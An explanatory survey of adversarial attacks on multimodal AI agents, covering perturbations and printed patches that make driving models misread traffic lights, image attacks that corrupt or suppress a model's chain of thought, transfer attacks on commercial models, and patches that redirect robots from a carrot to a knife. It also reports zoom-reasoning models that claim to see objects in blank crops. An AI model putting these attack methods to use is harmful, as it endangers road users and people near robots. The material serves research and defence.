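# Attacks on the intermediate decisions of multimodal AI agents

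## What an intermediate decision is and how it can be attacked

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes images, video or audio as well as text and produces text or actions. A multimodal agent is a system that uses such a model to act over several steps, on a screen, in a vehicle or through a robot. Before it acts, the agent has to make smaller judgements, such as what is in the scene, what will happen next and what to do first. Each of these judgements is an intermediate decision if later steps can use it. Examples include a caption, a predicted hazard, a subtask and a box around a target.

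An attacker can target an agent's final action or any judgement the agent makes before it, whereas an ordinary image classifier has only its label to target. The evidence is mixed on whether the earlier judgements make better targets.

### From pixels to a braking car

A car approaches a junction where the light is red and a van is coming from the left. The car has to read the light, predict that the van will cross, and brake.

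*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving system that handles scenes like this. It is a vision-language-action model, a robotics term for a multimodal model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Here, the model controls a car instead of a robot. An image encoder (a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers) converts the frames from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model takes in these tokens and the car's recent motion, then generates a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer or action. In this system the reasoning is text, though other systems use boxes or planned paths. For the car at the junction, it might be "The light is red and the van is about to enter the junction, so stop at the line." A final component turns all this into a path of 64 points,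 ten for each second ahead. As the car moves, the process repeats with new camera images. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to path.

NVIDIA's researchers treat images, motion, reasoning and path as one sequence in which each item depends on everything before it. They want the reasoning to help determine the path, not just explain it. They report up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a baseline that outputs only the path.

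Suppose an attacker can alter the camera image and wants the car to run the red light. An attack on the final command changes only that command, from "brake" to "keep going". The reasoning still mentions a red light, a van and a reason to stop, so the action contradicts it. An attack on the reading of the light changes that early judgement from red to green, and the model may then conclude by itself that the van will give way and the car can carry on. This reasoning is consistent, but it rests on a misread light. *Alpamayo-R1* lists runtime safety cross-checks among the benefits of written reasoning. A check that only compared the reasoning with the action could catch the first attack but would miss the second. However, the van is still in the image, and if it isn't slowing down, that is a fair clue that the car's light is red.

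Something similar has happened on a test track, with a system that contains no language model. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) put printed patterns under a traffic light and let their research car drive towards it autonomously. At medium distances, the car's software classified the red light as green, and the car drove on without slowing. Closer in, the classification sometimes switched between red and green, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within two metres, the software consistently classified the light as red, but this was too late for the car to stop at the line, and it came to rest inside the junction.

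### Perturbations, patches and the attacker's objective

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker has computed to cause a model to make a mistake. It can cover the whole image and be too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial patch confines the change to one visible region, which the attacker can print and place in the scene. Pavlitska and colleagues chose a patch under the traffic light because the lamp is hard to reach.

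An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen wrong outcome, such as red read as green, and untargeted if any wrong outcome will do, including no reading at all. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel should change. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, so they query the model repeatedly or work out the perturbation on another model and hope it transfers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest are in between or mixed. In a backdoor attack, someone uses training to plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

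Most attacks on a finished model share one objective. Write x for the image, q for the text prompt, δ for the change to the image and y* for the output that the attacker wants. A targeted attack then solves:

maximise over δ: log p(y* | x + δ, q), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the change to the image, no larger than ε, that makes the chosen output most probable. Jain and colleagues write this as minimising a loss between the model's output and the target. With the usual loss for language models, the negative log-probability, this is equivalent to maximising the target's probability. An untargeted attack instead lowers the probability of the correct output. The double bars in the formula stand for a measure of the change's size. One common measure limits how much any single pixel may change, and another limits how many pixels may change. With a patch, the limit is mostly on location,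 since the attacker may heavily change the pixels inside the region but may not change those outside it.

The formula leaves open what y* is. It can be an action, a piece of reasoning, or both. If r is the reasoning and a the action, the rules of probability give:

p(r, a | x + δ, q) = p(r | x + δ, q) × p(a | r, x + δ, q)

An attacker who targets the final command chooses an action, whatever the value of r. An attacker who targets the reading of the light chooses a false r and raises the first factor, but also needs the second factor, the chance that the model acts on the false reading, to be high. The follow-through rate estimates this chance in experiments. It is the share of trials with an attacker-corrupted intermediate decision that end in the attacker's intended outcome. It differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of all trials that meet the attacker's stated criterion,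 which varies between studies.

### Where an intermediate decision can sit

The simplest place for an intermediate decision is inside one generated chain. The driving model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) first identifies the critical objects, then writes an explanation of about 100 words, then picks a speed and a command from fixed categories, and finally predicts a four-second path that depends on all of these. If the model wrongly writes "green" early in the chain, that error can affect everything it generates afterwards. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead breaks the chain into fields and generates the independent ones, such as lane, traffic sign and critical objects, at the same time. In that design, a wrong traffic sign cannot affect the list of critical objects through the text, though the same altered image could still corrupt both.

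Text that looks like an intermediate step may also have no effect on the action. The model in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) has one output head that computes throttle and steering from an internal state and another that writes the reasoning. This design doesn't require the controls to depend on the written reasoning, so an attacker who changed only the words might change only the explanation. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's action component uses the language model's stored internal state for the images, the prompt and the reasoning together, so the false word "green" reaches it along with the image of the light.

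In other systems, one stage of a pipeline passes the decision to the next. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) describes a procedure that calls a model separately for a scene description, the driving intent and the major objects, then passes the answers to another call that predicts speed and curvature. Driving software had such hand-overs long before language models, and they were already a weak point. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports a search for perception errors that would make the planning stage fail. It found errors that caused planning failures even though the perception output scored well on standard metrics. In one left turn, a single missed detection caused the failure.

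Web agents often consist of several software components, possibly from different makers. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, represent such an agent as a graph. A captioner describes an image in words, a policy model chooses the action, an evaluator judges whether the task is done, and arrows show the intermediate outputs passed between them. An attacker's access can differ between components. For example, an attacker may have the parameters of an open-source captioner but know nothing about the commercial model that receives its captions.

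A decision can also be intermediate in time, as one step in a sequence. Some agents make stateless decisions, each based only on the current image and prompt, with no memory of earlier ones. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenVLA, a robot-control model, as an example and writes the action at step k as y_k = M(x_k, p_k), where M is the model, x_k the current image and p_k the current prompt. If a stateless car misreads a traffic light in one frame, the mistake affects later decisions only by changing where the car is. The attacker therefore has to fool the car repeatedly, but the car has no memory of a correct reading to contradict the false one. Agents that keep a history can be attacked between deciding and acting. In a phone experiment in *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025), a well-timed notification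 changed the screen after the agent had settled on its action. The agent's reasoning was the same as in the undisturbed run, but it opened the wrong app.

Finally, one agent can pass a decision to another. For example, a roadside camera system could report "green" to the car. The receiving agent may not be able to see the light at all, or may have a better view of it than the sender.

### Whether a corrupted step spreads or gets corrected

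The first version of the *Semantic Router* paper, *On the Feasibility of Hijacking MLLMs' Decision Chain via One Perturbation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), made the case for attacking steps. It argued that a system can easily correct an isolated mistake, while cascading errors can lead to severe risks. A false reading of the light becomes a premise for the prediction about the van, which becomes a premise for the decision to drive on. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise describes an attack meant to make errors grow as they pass from perception through prediction to planning. The 2026 abstract of *Semantic Router* no longer contains the argument about cascades. The decisions in *Semantic Router* are stateless, so no false premise passes from one to the next in memory, though their effects still add up in the vehicle's path.

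However, each further step is also a chance to detect the error and recover. If four later steps each had an independent 20% chance of catching the false "green", it would survive all four only about 41% of the time. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the steps are independent. A step that uses new evidence, such as another camera or a stored map, may well catch the error, while a step that uses only the earlier text or the same altered image may have almost no chance.

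Driving experiments give the second argument some support. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) took representative earlier attacks that hide objects from a detector and ran them in closed-loop driving, where each action affects the next image. None caused a collision or a traffic violation. The effects improved significantly once the researchers designed the attack around the whole system, so the earlier failures were due more to the design of the attacks than to the safety of the cars. Pavlitska and colleagues found their full driving pipeline much harder to fool than a single detector. At junctions with several relevant lights, the car chose the correct manoeuvre as long as one light was unaffected. It is still poorly understood why some attacks that fool a component change the car's behaviour and others don't, and *A Taxonomy of System-Level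 Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes a lack of research on this question.

Adding a step can also give attackers another way to compromise the agent. Wu and colleagues found that an evaluator cut attack success by 23% in relative terms when the evaluator itself was not attacked. When they attacked the evaluator too, attack success was higher than for the agent without an evaluator, by 15% according to their abstract and 20% according to their introduction.

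*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how reasoning and driving are linked. It tested two Alpamayo models by leaving the images unchanged and corrupting the text input with misspellings, odd capitals and scrambled words, trying many variants per scene. On the older model, Alpamayo 1, between 76% and 89% of attempts changed the meaning of the reasoning, but the driving changed little. In these successful cases the collision rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, whereas successful attacks on the path itself raised it by 5.8 points. Across the tests, large changes in the reasoning often came with small changes in the path, and the reverse also happened. This is some evidence against the idea that corrupting the reasoning also corrupts the action. It is limited because random typos change the reasoning without planting a specific,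 coherent falsehood such as "the light is green", which is what a serious attacker would want.

The newer model, Alpamayo 1.5, had additional reinforcement learning (training by reward) and resisted the typos better, with its reasoning changing in 42% to 63% of attempts. But when the reasoning did change, Teymoorianfard and colleagues saw more consistent harm, including higher collision rates for several kinds of change. Reward training may tie the car's actions more closely to its reasoning, even when that reasoning is false. NVIDIA used reward training to make the original Alpamayo-R1's actions match its reasoning, and reported a 37% gain in consistency. The *ReasonBreak* experiments don't isolate whether this caused the more consistent harm in Alpamayo 1.5.

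## Adversarial images against a model's reasoning and against its answer

The typos in *ReasonBreak* changed a driving model's reasoning more or less at random. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute an image perturbation to change the answer, the reasoning before it, or both. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) made an early direct comparison of these attacks. It used visual question answering, with no car or robot involved. The model receives an image and a question, writes a chain of thought, and picks one of several lettered answers.

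Wang and colleagues attacked three open models, MiniGPT4 (in two sizes), OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. LLaVA could not reason step by step, so they fine-tuned it to do so. They prompted each model to write a rationale of at least three sentences and then choose an answer. The questions came from A-OKVQA, which tests common sense about everyday scenes, and ScienceQA, which draws on school science curricula. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when it reasoned, so accuracy with reasoning was 100% before the attack. The attacker could change the image slightly but not the text, and any wrong answer counted as success.

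### Three objectives for one image

Write t for the model's output on the altered image and t₀ for its output on the original. Let a(t) be the chosen letter and r(t) the sentences before it. Each attack looks for a small image change that maximises one of these scores:

- answer attack: CE(a(t), a(t₀))
- rationale attack: KL(r(t), r(t₀)) + CE(a(t), a(t₀))
- stop-reasoning attack: −CE(t, s) + CE(a(t), a(t₀))

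CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the original letter. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the model's word probabilities for the rationale before and after the image is changed. The s in the last line is a sentence that gives only the answer, with an empty slot for the letter, and the output ends after it. The minus sign rewards outputs that match this sentence, so a successful attack makes the model give a letter without writing a rationale.

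The three attacks differ in how they affect the reasoning r in the product p(r | x + δ, q) × p(a | r, x + δ, q). The answer attack does not constrain r. The rationale attack pushes r away from what the model would have written, in whatever direction is easiest. The stop-reasoning attack makes r empty, so the model must answer directly from the altered image.

The table gives the accuracy that remained, in per cent.

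| Model | Dataset | No reasoning, no attack | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B | A-OKVQA | 61 | 1 | 16 | 29 | 3 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | ScienceQA | 66 | 1 | 32 | 44 | 11 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | A-OKVQA | 43 | 1 | 18 | 37 | 11 |
| MiniGPT4-13B | ScienceQA | 64 | 14 | 34 | 46 | 31 |
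| OpenFlamingo | A-OKVQA | 35 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| OpenFlamingo | ScienceQA | 35 | 4 | 35 | 29 | 20 |
| LLaVA | A-OKVQA | 92 | 1 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 83 | 1 | 57 | 49 | 22 |

Reasoning gave some protection against the answer attack. Models that reasoned kept between 8 and 56 percentage points more accuracy than models that answered directly. Wang and colleagues mostly call this gain marginal, because the attack still made the reasoning models fail between 43% and 89% of the questions they had previously got right, though "marginal" seems to understate the gain for LLaVA on ScienceQA. The choice of questions also slightly favours reasoning, since the models got some of them wrong without reasoning even when not attacked.

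Adding the rationale to the objective lowered accuracy more than the plain answer attack did for OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, but less for MiniGPT4. The stop-reasoning attack lowered accuracy the most in every row, and it was still the most effective when Wang and colleagues halved the permitted change to the image for MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo. The individual figures are noisy, though. On ScienceQA, the answer attack left MiniGPT4 with 32% accuracy at the full limit but 26% at half of it, even though a tighter limit should weaken the attack.

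Losing the chain of thought explains only part of the drop in accuracy. LLaVA answered 92% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly without reasoning on clean images, so skipping the rationale does it little harm by itself. Its fall to 12% came mostly from the part of the objective that targets the answer letter, which is evidently easier to change when the model produces no rationale. OpenFlamingo, however, answered only 35% correctly without reasoning on clean images, so the missing rationale may account for most of its drop.

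### What skipping the chain shows about attacking steps

On MiniGPT4, the rationale attack was the least effective, and the most effective attack removed the reasoning steps. The rationale attack is a poor test of whether corrupting a step is the best way to corrupt an outcome, because its objective rewards any change to the original rationale, even one unrelated to the question.

Wang and colleagues sorted 100 rationale-attacked samples per model by what had changed in the rationale. A "key" change altered words that the answer depends on, and a "trivial" change altered only other words. Successful attacks had often changed the key words, while failed attacks usually left the rationale intact or made only trivial changes. They conclude that the crucial information is hard to identify and even harder to modify efficiently. An attacker who chose a specific false premise in advance would not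 have to search for that information in the same way, but Wang and colleagues did not test how well such an attack would work.

Attacking the answer was also hard to separate from attacking the reasoning. The answer attack's objective contains no term for the rationale, yet when the attack succeeded, the rationale had changed in 100% of cases on MiniGPT4, 98% on LLaVA and 84% on OpenFlamingo. In one example from a separate image classification test, the attacked model gave a coherent but false description of a giant panda picture, calling it a black-and-white photograph of a bison with a shaggy coat, and then answered "bison". These results don't prove that the changed rationale caused the wrong answer, because the altered image affects both. Some changed rationales may also differ from the originals only in trivial wording.

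Reasoning may protect the model less than it appears to, because the search for adversarial images used a shortcut. Generating a full rationale at every step is slow, so Wang and colleagues mostly computed the answer's probability with an earlier rationale already filled in, and refreshed that text only periodically. The search ended once the answer came out wrong under this shortcut, and the model then generated its output afresh. If the new rationale led back to the correct letter, the attack counted as a failure and they did not try again. A long text before the answer leaves more room for the fresh output to differ from the filled-in text than a bare answer sentence does. Some of the gap between the answer attack and the stop-reasoning attack may therefore come from a weaker search rather than from the reasoning itself.

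The protection also depended on the task. On simple image classification, where the model chose among 4, 8 or 16 kinds of object, the answer attack reduced MiniGPT4's accuracy to between 1% and 4% with reasoning and to 0% without it. When an image can be classified without reasoning, a rationale seems to add very little for the attacker to overcome.

The stop-reasoning attack is less clearly the best option for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. In a targeted test on MiniGPT4, Wang and colleagues picked a wrong letter at random and measured how often the model chose it. On ScienceQA the stop-reasoning attack succeeded 65% of the time, against 50% for the answer attack and 38% for the rationale attack. On A-OKVQA the figures were 63%, 61% and 52%, so its lead over the answer attack was much smaller. The untargeted tests also count a missing answer as a success, as in two of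 the printed examples, where the stop-reasoning attack made the model stop before it answered. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the model, but not for one who needs a specific error, such as a car reading a red light as green.

Skipping the reasoning has practical limits too. On MiniGPT4 with A-OKVQA, about 5% of the attacked samples still contained reasoning. The attack also needs a model that can produce its answer without the chain. Some robot models turn their written plan into movement, so an attacker may gain more by changing the plan than by deleting it. Wang and colleagues report that a simple output check for missing reasoning raised too many false alarms, because easy images don't call for reasoning. A verifier that scores each step would also have no steps to score.

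### Transferable images and models trained to reason

The models in *Stop Reasoning!* are now old, and they reasoned because prompting or fine-tuning made them. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 popularised models that zoom into parts of an image as they reason. Wang and colleagues left out commercial models because outsiders cannot compute gradients through them, but black-box attacks that transfer from open models can still work on them.

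Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, present a strong attack of this kind, M-Attack-V2. The attacker chooses a second image whose content the model should report, and alters the first image until open image encoders represent the two in nearly the same way. Where f is an encoder, x the original image and x′ the image with the false content, the attacker solves:

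maximise over δ: cos(f(x + δ), f(x′)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction. This objective targets the encoder's representation of the image, which is computed before any chain of thought begins. It doesn't include a question, reasoning or answer.

An earlier version, M-Attack, compared a random cut-out of one image with a random cut-out of the other at each step of the search. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that successive cut-outs gave almost unrelated instructions about how to change the pixels, even where they overlapped heavily. The encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from K cut-outs. If each gradient has variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ̄, the variance of the average is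 at most:

σ²/K + (K − 1)ρ̄σ²/K

Using more cut-outs shrinks the first term, but the second remains to the extent that the errors are correlated. The attack also aligns the altered image with a few other pictures similar in meaning to x′, which keeps the search from overfitting to the incidental details of a single picture.

M-Attack-V2 succeeded against o3 in 98% of trials, meaning that a judge model scored the response above a threshold for how well it conveyed the false content. The keywords that people wrote for each false image better show how much of it the responses conveyed. The responses matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 91% of trials, at least half in 71%, and all of them in 23%.

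Zhao, Li and colleagues also looked at o3's visible reasoning, which was sometimes brief and sometimes absent. For some images o3 mentioned suspicious visual artefacts, and in one example it flagged the central area as uncertain and zoomed in to inspect it, but the final answer still followed the false content. The examples are not enough to tell how often this happens, but they show that a model can write down a correct doubt about an image and then ignore it when answering. This is the reverse of a false reasoning step spreading to later steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues point out that reasoning in text does not directly alter the visual features that the model receives. Zooming in supplies new features, but the enlarged region comes from the same altered image.

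A test on GPT-5 comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because it varied reasoning effort within one model. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 100% of trials at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. The share of responses with at least half the keywords fell from 79% at low effort to 73% at medium and 71% at high. With about 100 image pairs, differences this small may be due to chance, so extra reasoning seems to protect GPT-5 only slightly against this attack, if at all.

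Results on the newest models are more mixed. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98% on Grok 4.7 and 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol. On a larger set of 1,000 image pairs, the rates for the two OpenAI models were 53% and 52%. Adding two more open models to the search raised the two OpenAI models' rates on the smaller set to 73% and 75%. Rates also vary between runs, with several tests on Astra ranging from 60% to 69% at what appear to be the same settings. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran both OpenAI models at low reasoning effort, so long deliberation probably doesn't explain why they resisted the attack better. A change in how they process images might explain it, but the experiments don't test this.

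The perturbations are fairly hard to see. People who knew that some images were altered identified 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images at the standard limit and 27% when the limit was halved. Halving the limit also weakened the attack somewhat, reducing its success to 44% on Astra and 51% on Sol.

Cleaning the image worked much better than reasoning about it. Zhao, Li and colleagues used a generative model to remove the perturbation. A strong version of this purification cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 to between 6% and 8%, though it came close to generating a new image. This fits the idea that the perturbation corrupts the visual features and that the reasoning goes wrong because it relies on them.

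M-Attack-V2 therefore does not settle whether attacks on steps are more effective than attacks on outputs. It can be counted as a very effective attack on the earliest intermediate decision, the judgement of what is in the picture. But it corrupts everything that depends on the picture at the same time, including the answer, so its success can't show that the false judgement had to pass through the chain of thought to do harm.

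### Choosing where to look

When a model zooms in before answering, the choice of region is an intermediate decision with a visible result. *Reliable Thinking with Images* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the process into two stages. First the model writes a request for a region and software returns that crop of the image, possibly several times. Then the model reasons from the crops to an answer. Asked for the nearest restaurant, for instance, a model may zoom in on one further away and reason flawlessly to the wrong answer. The paper reports that ordinary mistakes in either stage led to wrong answers, even though nobody had attacked the models.

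Their remedy is to sample many attempts, discard those in which the model was unsure of its words in either stage, and take a weighted vote among the rest. This may work less well against an attacker, because all the attempts start from the same image and a perturbation could lead the model to the same wrong region each time, with high confidence.

A wrong crop can do harm only if the model uses what the crop shows. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so. They took questions about small details in large images, let each model request its first crop, and replaced the returned picture with a correct crop centred on the object in question, a random crop without the object, or a plain grey or black image. A judge model assessed whether the next passage of reasoning claimed that the object was visible.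 On swapped pictures, human annotators agreed with the judge in about 96% of cases.

The table gives the error rates in per cent for three existing models and for FaithTWI, the model that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained.

| Model | Correct crop: denied the object | Random crop: claimed the object | Grey image: claimed the object | Black image: claimed the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
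| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| FaithTWI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

DeepEyes wrote that it could see the object in almost any crop it received, including a black rectangle. PixelReasoner did better with random crops but was just as bad with blank ones. CodeV rarely made this mistake on the wrong crops, but it also wrote that the object was absent from 88% of the correct crops, so it tends to deny the object's presence whatever the crop contains.

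Human annotators also recorded what each model did after a crop of the wrong region. DeepEyes continued as if the object were there in 91% of cases and PixelReasoner in 85%. CodeV zoomed in again in 76% of cases, but it also reports the object missing from correct crops, so its retries are poor evidence that it checks the crop. FaithTWI zoomed in again in 92% of cases, and always did so after a blank image.

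DeepEyes often reached an answer before it received the crop. Its first passage of reasoning already contained an answer in 88% of questions, and the final answer matched it 95% of the time. When asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green before requesting a zoom. In such cases the zoom contributes little to the answer. This explanation doesn't apply to PixelReasoner or CodeV, which reached an answer early in only 22% and 8% of questions, respectively.

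Zhao, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data cause this. If a model can answer a training question from the whole image, it earns its reward whether or not it uses the crop. When they repeated the training of DeepEyes, its accuracy without zooming rose from 72% to 83%, but the rate at which it claimed to see absent objects also rose, from 52% to 100%. They trained FaithTWI on questions for which a correct crop improved the current model's accuracy by at least a set margin. On one benchmark of very large images, zooming raised FaithTWI's accuracy from 71.5% to 77.3%. The three existing models gained at most three points from zooming on any benchmark tested and sometimes lost accuracy.

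Corrupting the crop of a model like DeepEyes might achieve little, because the model has usually already chosen its answer from the full image. A model like FaithTWI relies more on its crops, which makes them a more valuable target, but a crude substitution prompts it to look again. An attacker would probably need a crop that shows a plausible object with a false detail. The results for the two Alpamayo models in *ReasonBreak* suggest a similar trade-off. The crop experiments can't confirm the parallel, because their error rates describe the first response after the swap, not the final answer, and they give no follow-through rate.

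Researchers can also swap the crop inside their own software, without perturbing the image as an attack would. An attacker would have to alter the image so that the model requests the wrong region, or so that the right region shows something false when enlarged. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tried neither, and Li, Yang and colleagues studied only natural errors. M-Attack-V2 comes nearest, because o3 zoomed in on an altered image and still gave the false answer, but the attack's objective contains no term for which region the model requests. Replacing only the first crop also makes recovery easy, since FaithTWI's next zoom returned a genuine part of the image and usually found the object. A perturbation spread across the whole image would still be present in the second crop.

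## Redirecting a robot through its own plan

Some robots choose a region of an image before they move, much as a model does when it zooms in. If such a robot draws its target box around the wrong object, its arm may reach for that object. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of intermediate decision in *TRAP*. In their main physical test, a user told a robot to pick up a carrot, and a printed patch on the table sometimes made it pick up a knife instead, without any change to the instruction.

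The attack is white-box. The attacker knows which objects are likely to be on the table but not where they will be. They can measure the camera's view of the table and how printing changes the patch's colours, but they can influence the robot only through the patch.

### Three robot models and their plans

Huang and colleagues chose three vision-language-action models whose chains of thought take different forms.

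MolmoAct generates tokens that describe first depth, then a path across the camera image, and finally the movement. GraspVLA, which specialises in picking things up, predicts boxes around the target object in its front and side camera views, then a grasp pose (the position and angle of the gripper). A separate component turns these predictions into continuous motion. InstructVLA writes its next subtask in words. It then combines those words with the image and the instruction to predict an internal code, which another component decodes into motion.

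The attack targets only the part of each plan that depends most clearly on the task: MolmoAct's path, GraspVLA's boxes and InstructVLA's subtask. Depth is the same whichever object the robot is meant to pick up, so there was little reason to change it. Huang and colleagues left GraspVLA's grasp pose alone because boxes are easier for an attacker to obtain.

### When the plan and the instruction disagree

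Before making any patches, Huang and colleagues tested whether a different plan would change the robot's movement. In a masking test, each model generated its plan from the real instruction, then chose its action with the instruction hidden. In a mismatch test, the researchers paired the plan for one task with the instruction for another, such as a plan to reach the apple with an instruction to pick up the knife. They repeated the change at every step until the run ended.

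GraspVLA hardly needed the instruction once it had a plan. It completed 94.2% of tasks under normal conditions and 92.6% with the instruction hidden. When the plan and the instruction specified different tasks, it completed the plan's task in 94.2% of runs and the instruction's task in none. This makes sense because its plan consists of a box and a grasp pose, which together specify nearly everything required to control the arm.

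The other two models were less one-sided. To measure which way a run leaned, Huang and colleagues compared the robot's trajectory with two reference trajectories, A and B. If s_A and s_B are its similarities to them, then:

score = (s_A − s_B) / (s_A + s_B)

In the mismatch test, A is the trajectory for the plan's task and B is the trajectory for the instruction's task. The similarities range from 0 to 1 and come from dynamic time warping, which lines up two trajectories even if one is slower. A score near 1 means the robot moved as the plan required, and a score near −1 means it moved as the instruction required.

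GraspVLA averaged 0.53, while MolmoAct and InstructVLA both averaged about 0.05, with individual runs on either side of zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that the plan and the instruction influence these two models about equally. But an arm that does neither task can also score near zero, and some runs probably ended that way, because both models completed fewer tasks than usual under masking and mismatch.

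### Planting a plan and a movement

Huang and colleagues recorded each unattacked model as it carried out two tasks in the same scenes, such as picking up an orange and picking up a can. They then used the plan and movement from one task as the target for a patch that had to work while the user asked for the other. Unlike the rationale attack in *Stop Reasoning!*, this attack aims for a specific plan, one that the model would produce by itself under a different instruction.

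Write x_δ for the camera image with the patch δ in place, q for the user's instruction, r* for the target plan and a* for the target movement. The attacker solves:

minimise over δ: L_reasoning + λ₁L_action + λ₂L_content + λ₃L_smooth

The λs set how much each term counts, and the attacker averages the total over many recorded scenes. The reasoning loss is small when the model gives the target plan a high probability:

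L_reasoning = −log p(r* | x_δ, q)

For MolmoAct, which generates movements as tokens, the action loss has the same form but assumes that the target plan is already in place:

L_action = −log p(a* | r*, x_δ, q)

With equal weights, these two losses add up to −log p(r*, a* | x_δ, q), so the joint attack on MolmoAct raises both the chance of the false plan and the chance that the model acts on it. GraspVLA and InstructVLA produce continuous movements, so their action loss is a squared distance, ‖f(a) − f(a*)‖², where f converts the model's output into points along a trajectory.

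The last two terms concern the patch's appearance. The content loss makes it resemble a picture of the attacker's choice, such as a sports car. The smoothness loss penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which would look odd and print badly. Huang and colleagues used both terms for the physical patches but not in the simulations.

### Attacking the plan, the action or both

In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared the joint attack with one that used only the action loss, one that used only the reasoning loss, and a patch of random noise. They tested five pairs of tasks per model and made a separate patch for each task. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task, so dropping the object or freezing did not count. The table gives success rates in per cent.

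| Attack | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 3.39 | 0.32 |
| Action only | 9.68 | 6.77 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning only | 49.52 | 4.03 | 69.04 |
| Reasoning and action | 48.06 | 33.71 | 75.84 |
| Reasoning and action, new object layouts | 48.00 | 31.60 | 75.20 |

For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, attacking the plan was far more effective than attacking the action. Adding the action loss to the reasoning loss made little difference to MolmoAct's success rate, though its average trajectory score (where A is the attacker's trajectory and B is the user's) rose from 0.34 to 0.39. The patches also worked when objects were in positions the attacker had not used when making the patches. In these new layouts, MolmoAct's trajectory score fell to 0.18, so the robot followed the attacker's trajectory less closely, but it finished the task about as often.

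InstructVLA is the exception. The reasoning-only patch made it write the attacker's subtask, but its movements degenerated into one repeated pattern, and it completed the attacker's task in only 4% of runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a weak or unstable link between InstructVLA's reasoning and its actions. The action loss helps because it also trains the patch to produce a workable movement.

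The reasoning-only attack worked on MolmoAct and failed on InstructVLA, even though the two models had almost the same score on the mismatch test. One difference between the test and the attack is that the test left the image unaltered, while the attack's patch changes the image as well as the plan. When Huang and colleagues plotted InstructVLA's internal features, those under the reasoning-only patch were clearly separate from the normal ones, while those under the joint patch stayed much closer. The reasoning-only attack may therefore have failed because the patch pushed InstructVLA's features so far from normal that the component producing the movement could no longer work properly, rather than because the model ignored the false subtask. A text swap with an unaltered image would help to tell these explanations apart, but the mismatch results are too ambiguous to do so.

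### Whether the action-only attack had a fair chance

The gap between the action-only and reasoning-only attacks is the most direct evidence so far for attacking an intermediate step instead of the output, but its strength depends on how good the action-only attack was. Huang and colleagues modelled that attack on earlier ones against robot models without explicit reasoning. They do not say which plan the attack assumed when they computed the patch.

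This could matter a lot for MolmoAct. If the search used the attacker's plan, it optimized the patch for a situation that was unlikely to occur in the test, because nothing in the action-only objective makes the model generate that plan. If the search used the user's plan, the patch had to make the model act against its own reasoning. Ideally, the search would learn to change the movement by changing the plan, but a generated plan is a series of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradients can't pass through the choice of a token. The action-only attack may therefore have done badly because its search couldn't use this method, even though a patch can change the movement that way. The filled-in rationales in *Stop Reasoning!* caused a similar difficulty.

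The GraspVLA result is easier to trust because the mismatch test supports it without using a patch. When the plan and the instruction disagreed, GraspVLA always followed the plan. An attack that leaves the box around the carrot is therefore unlikely to send the arm to the knife, and the action-only attack did no better than random noise.

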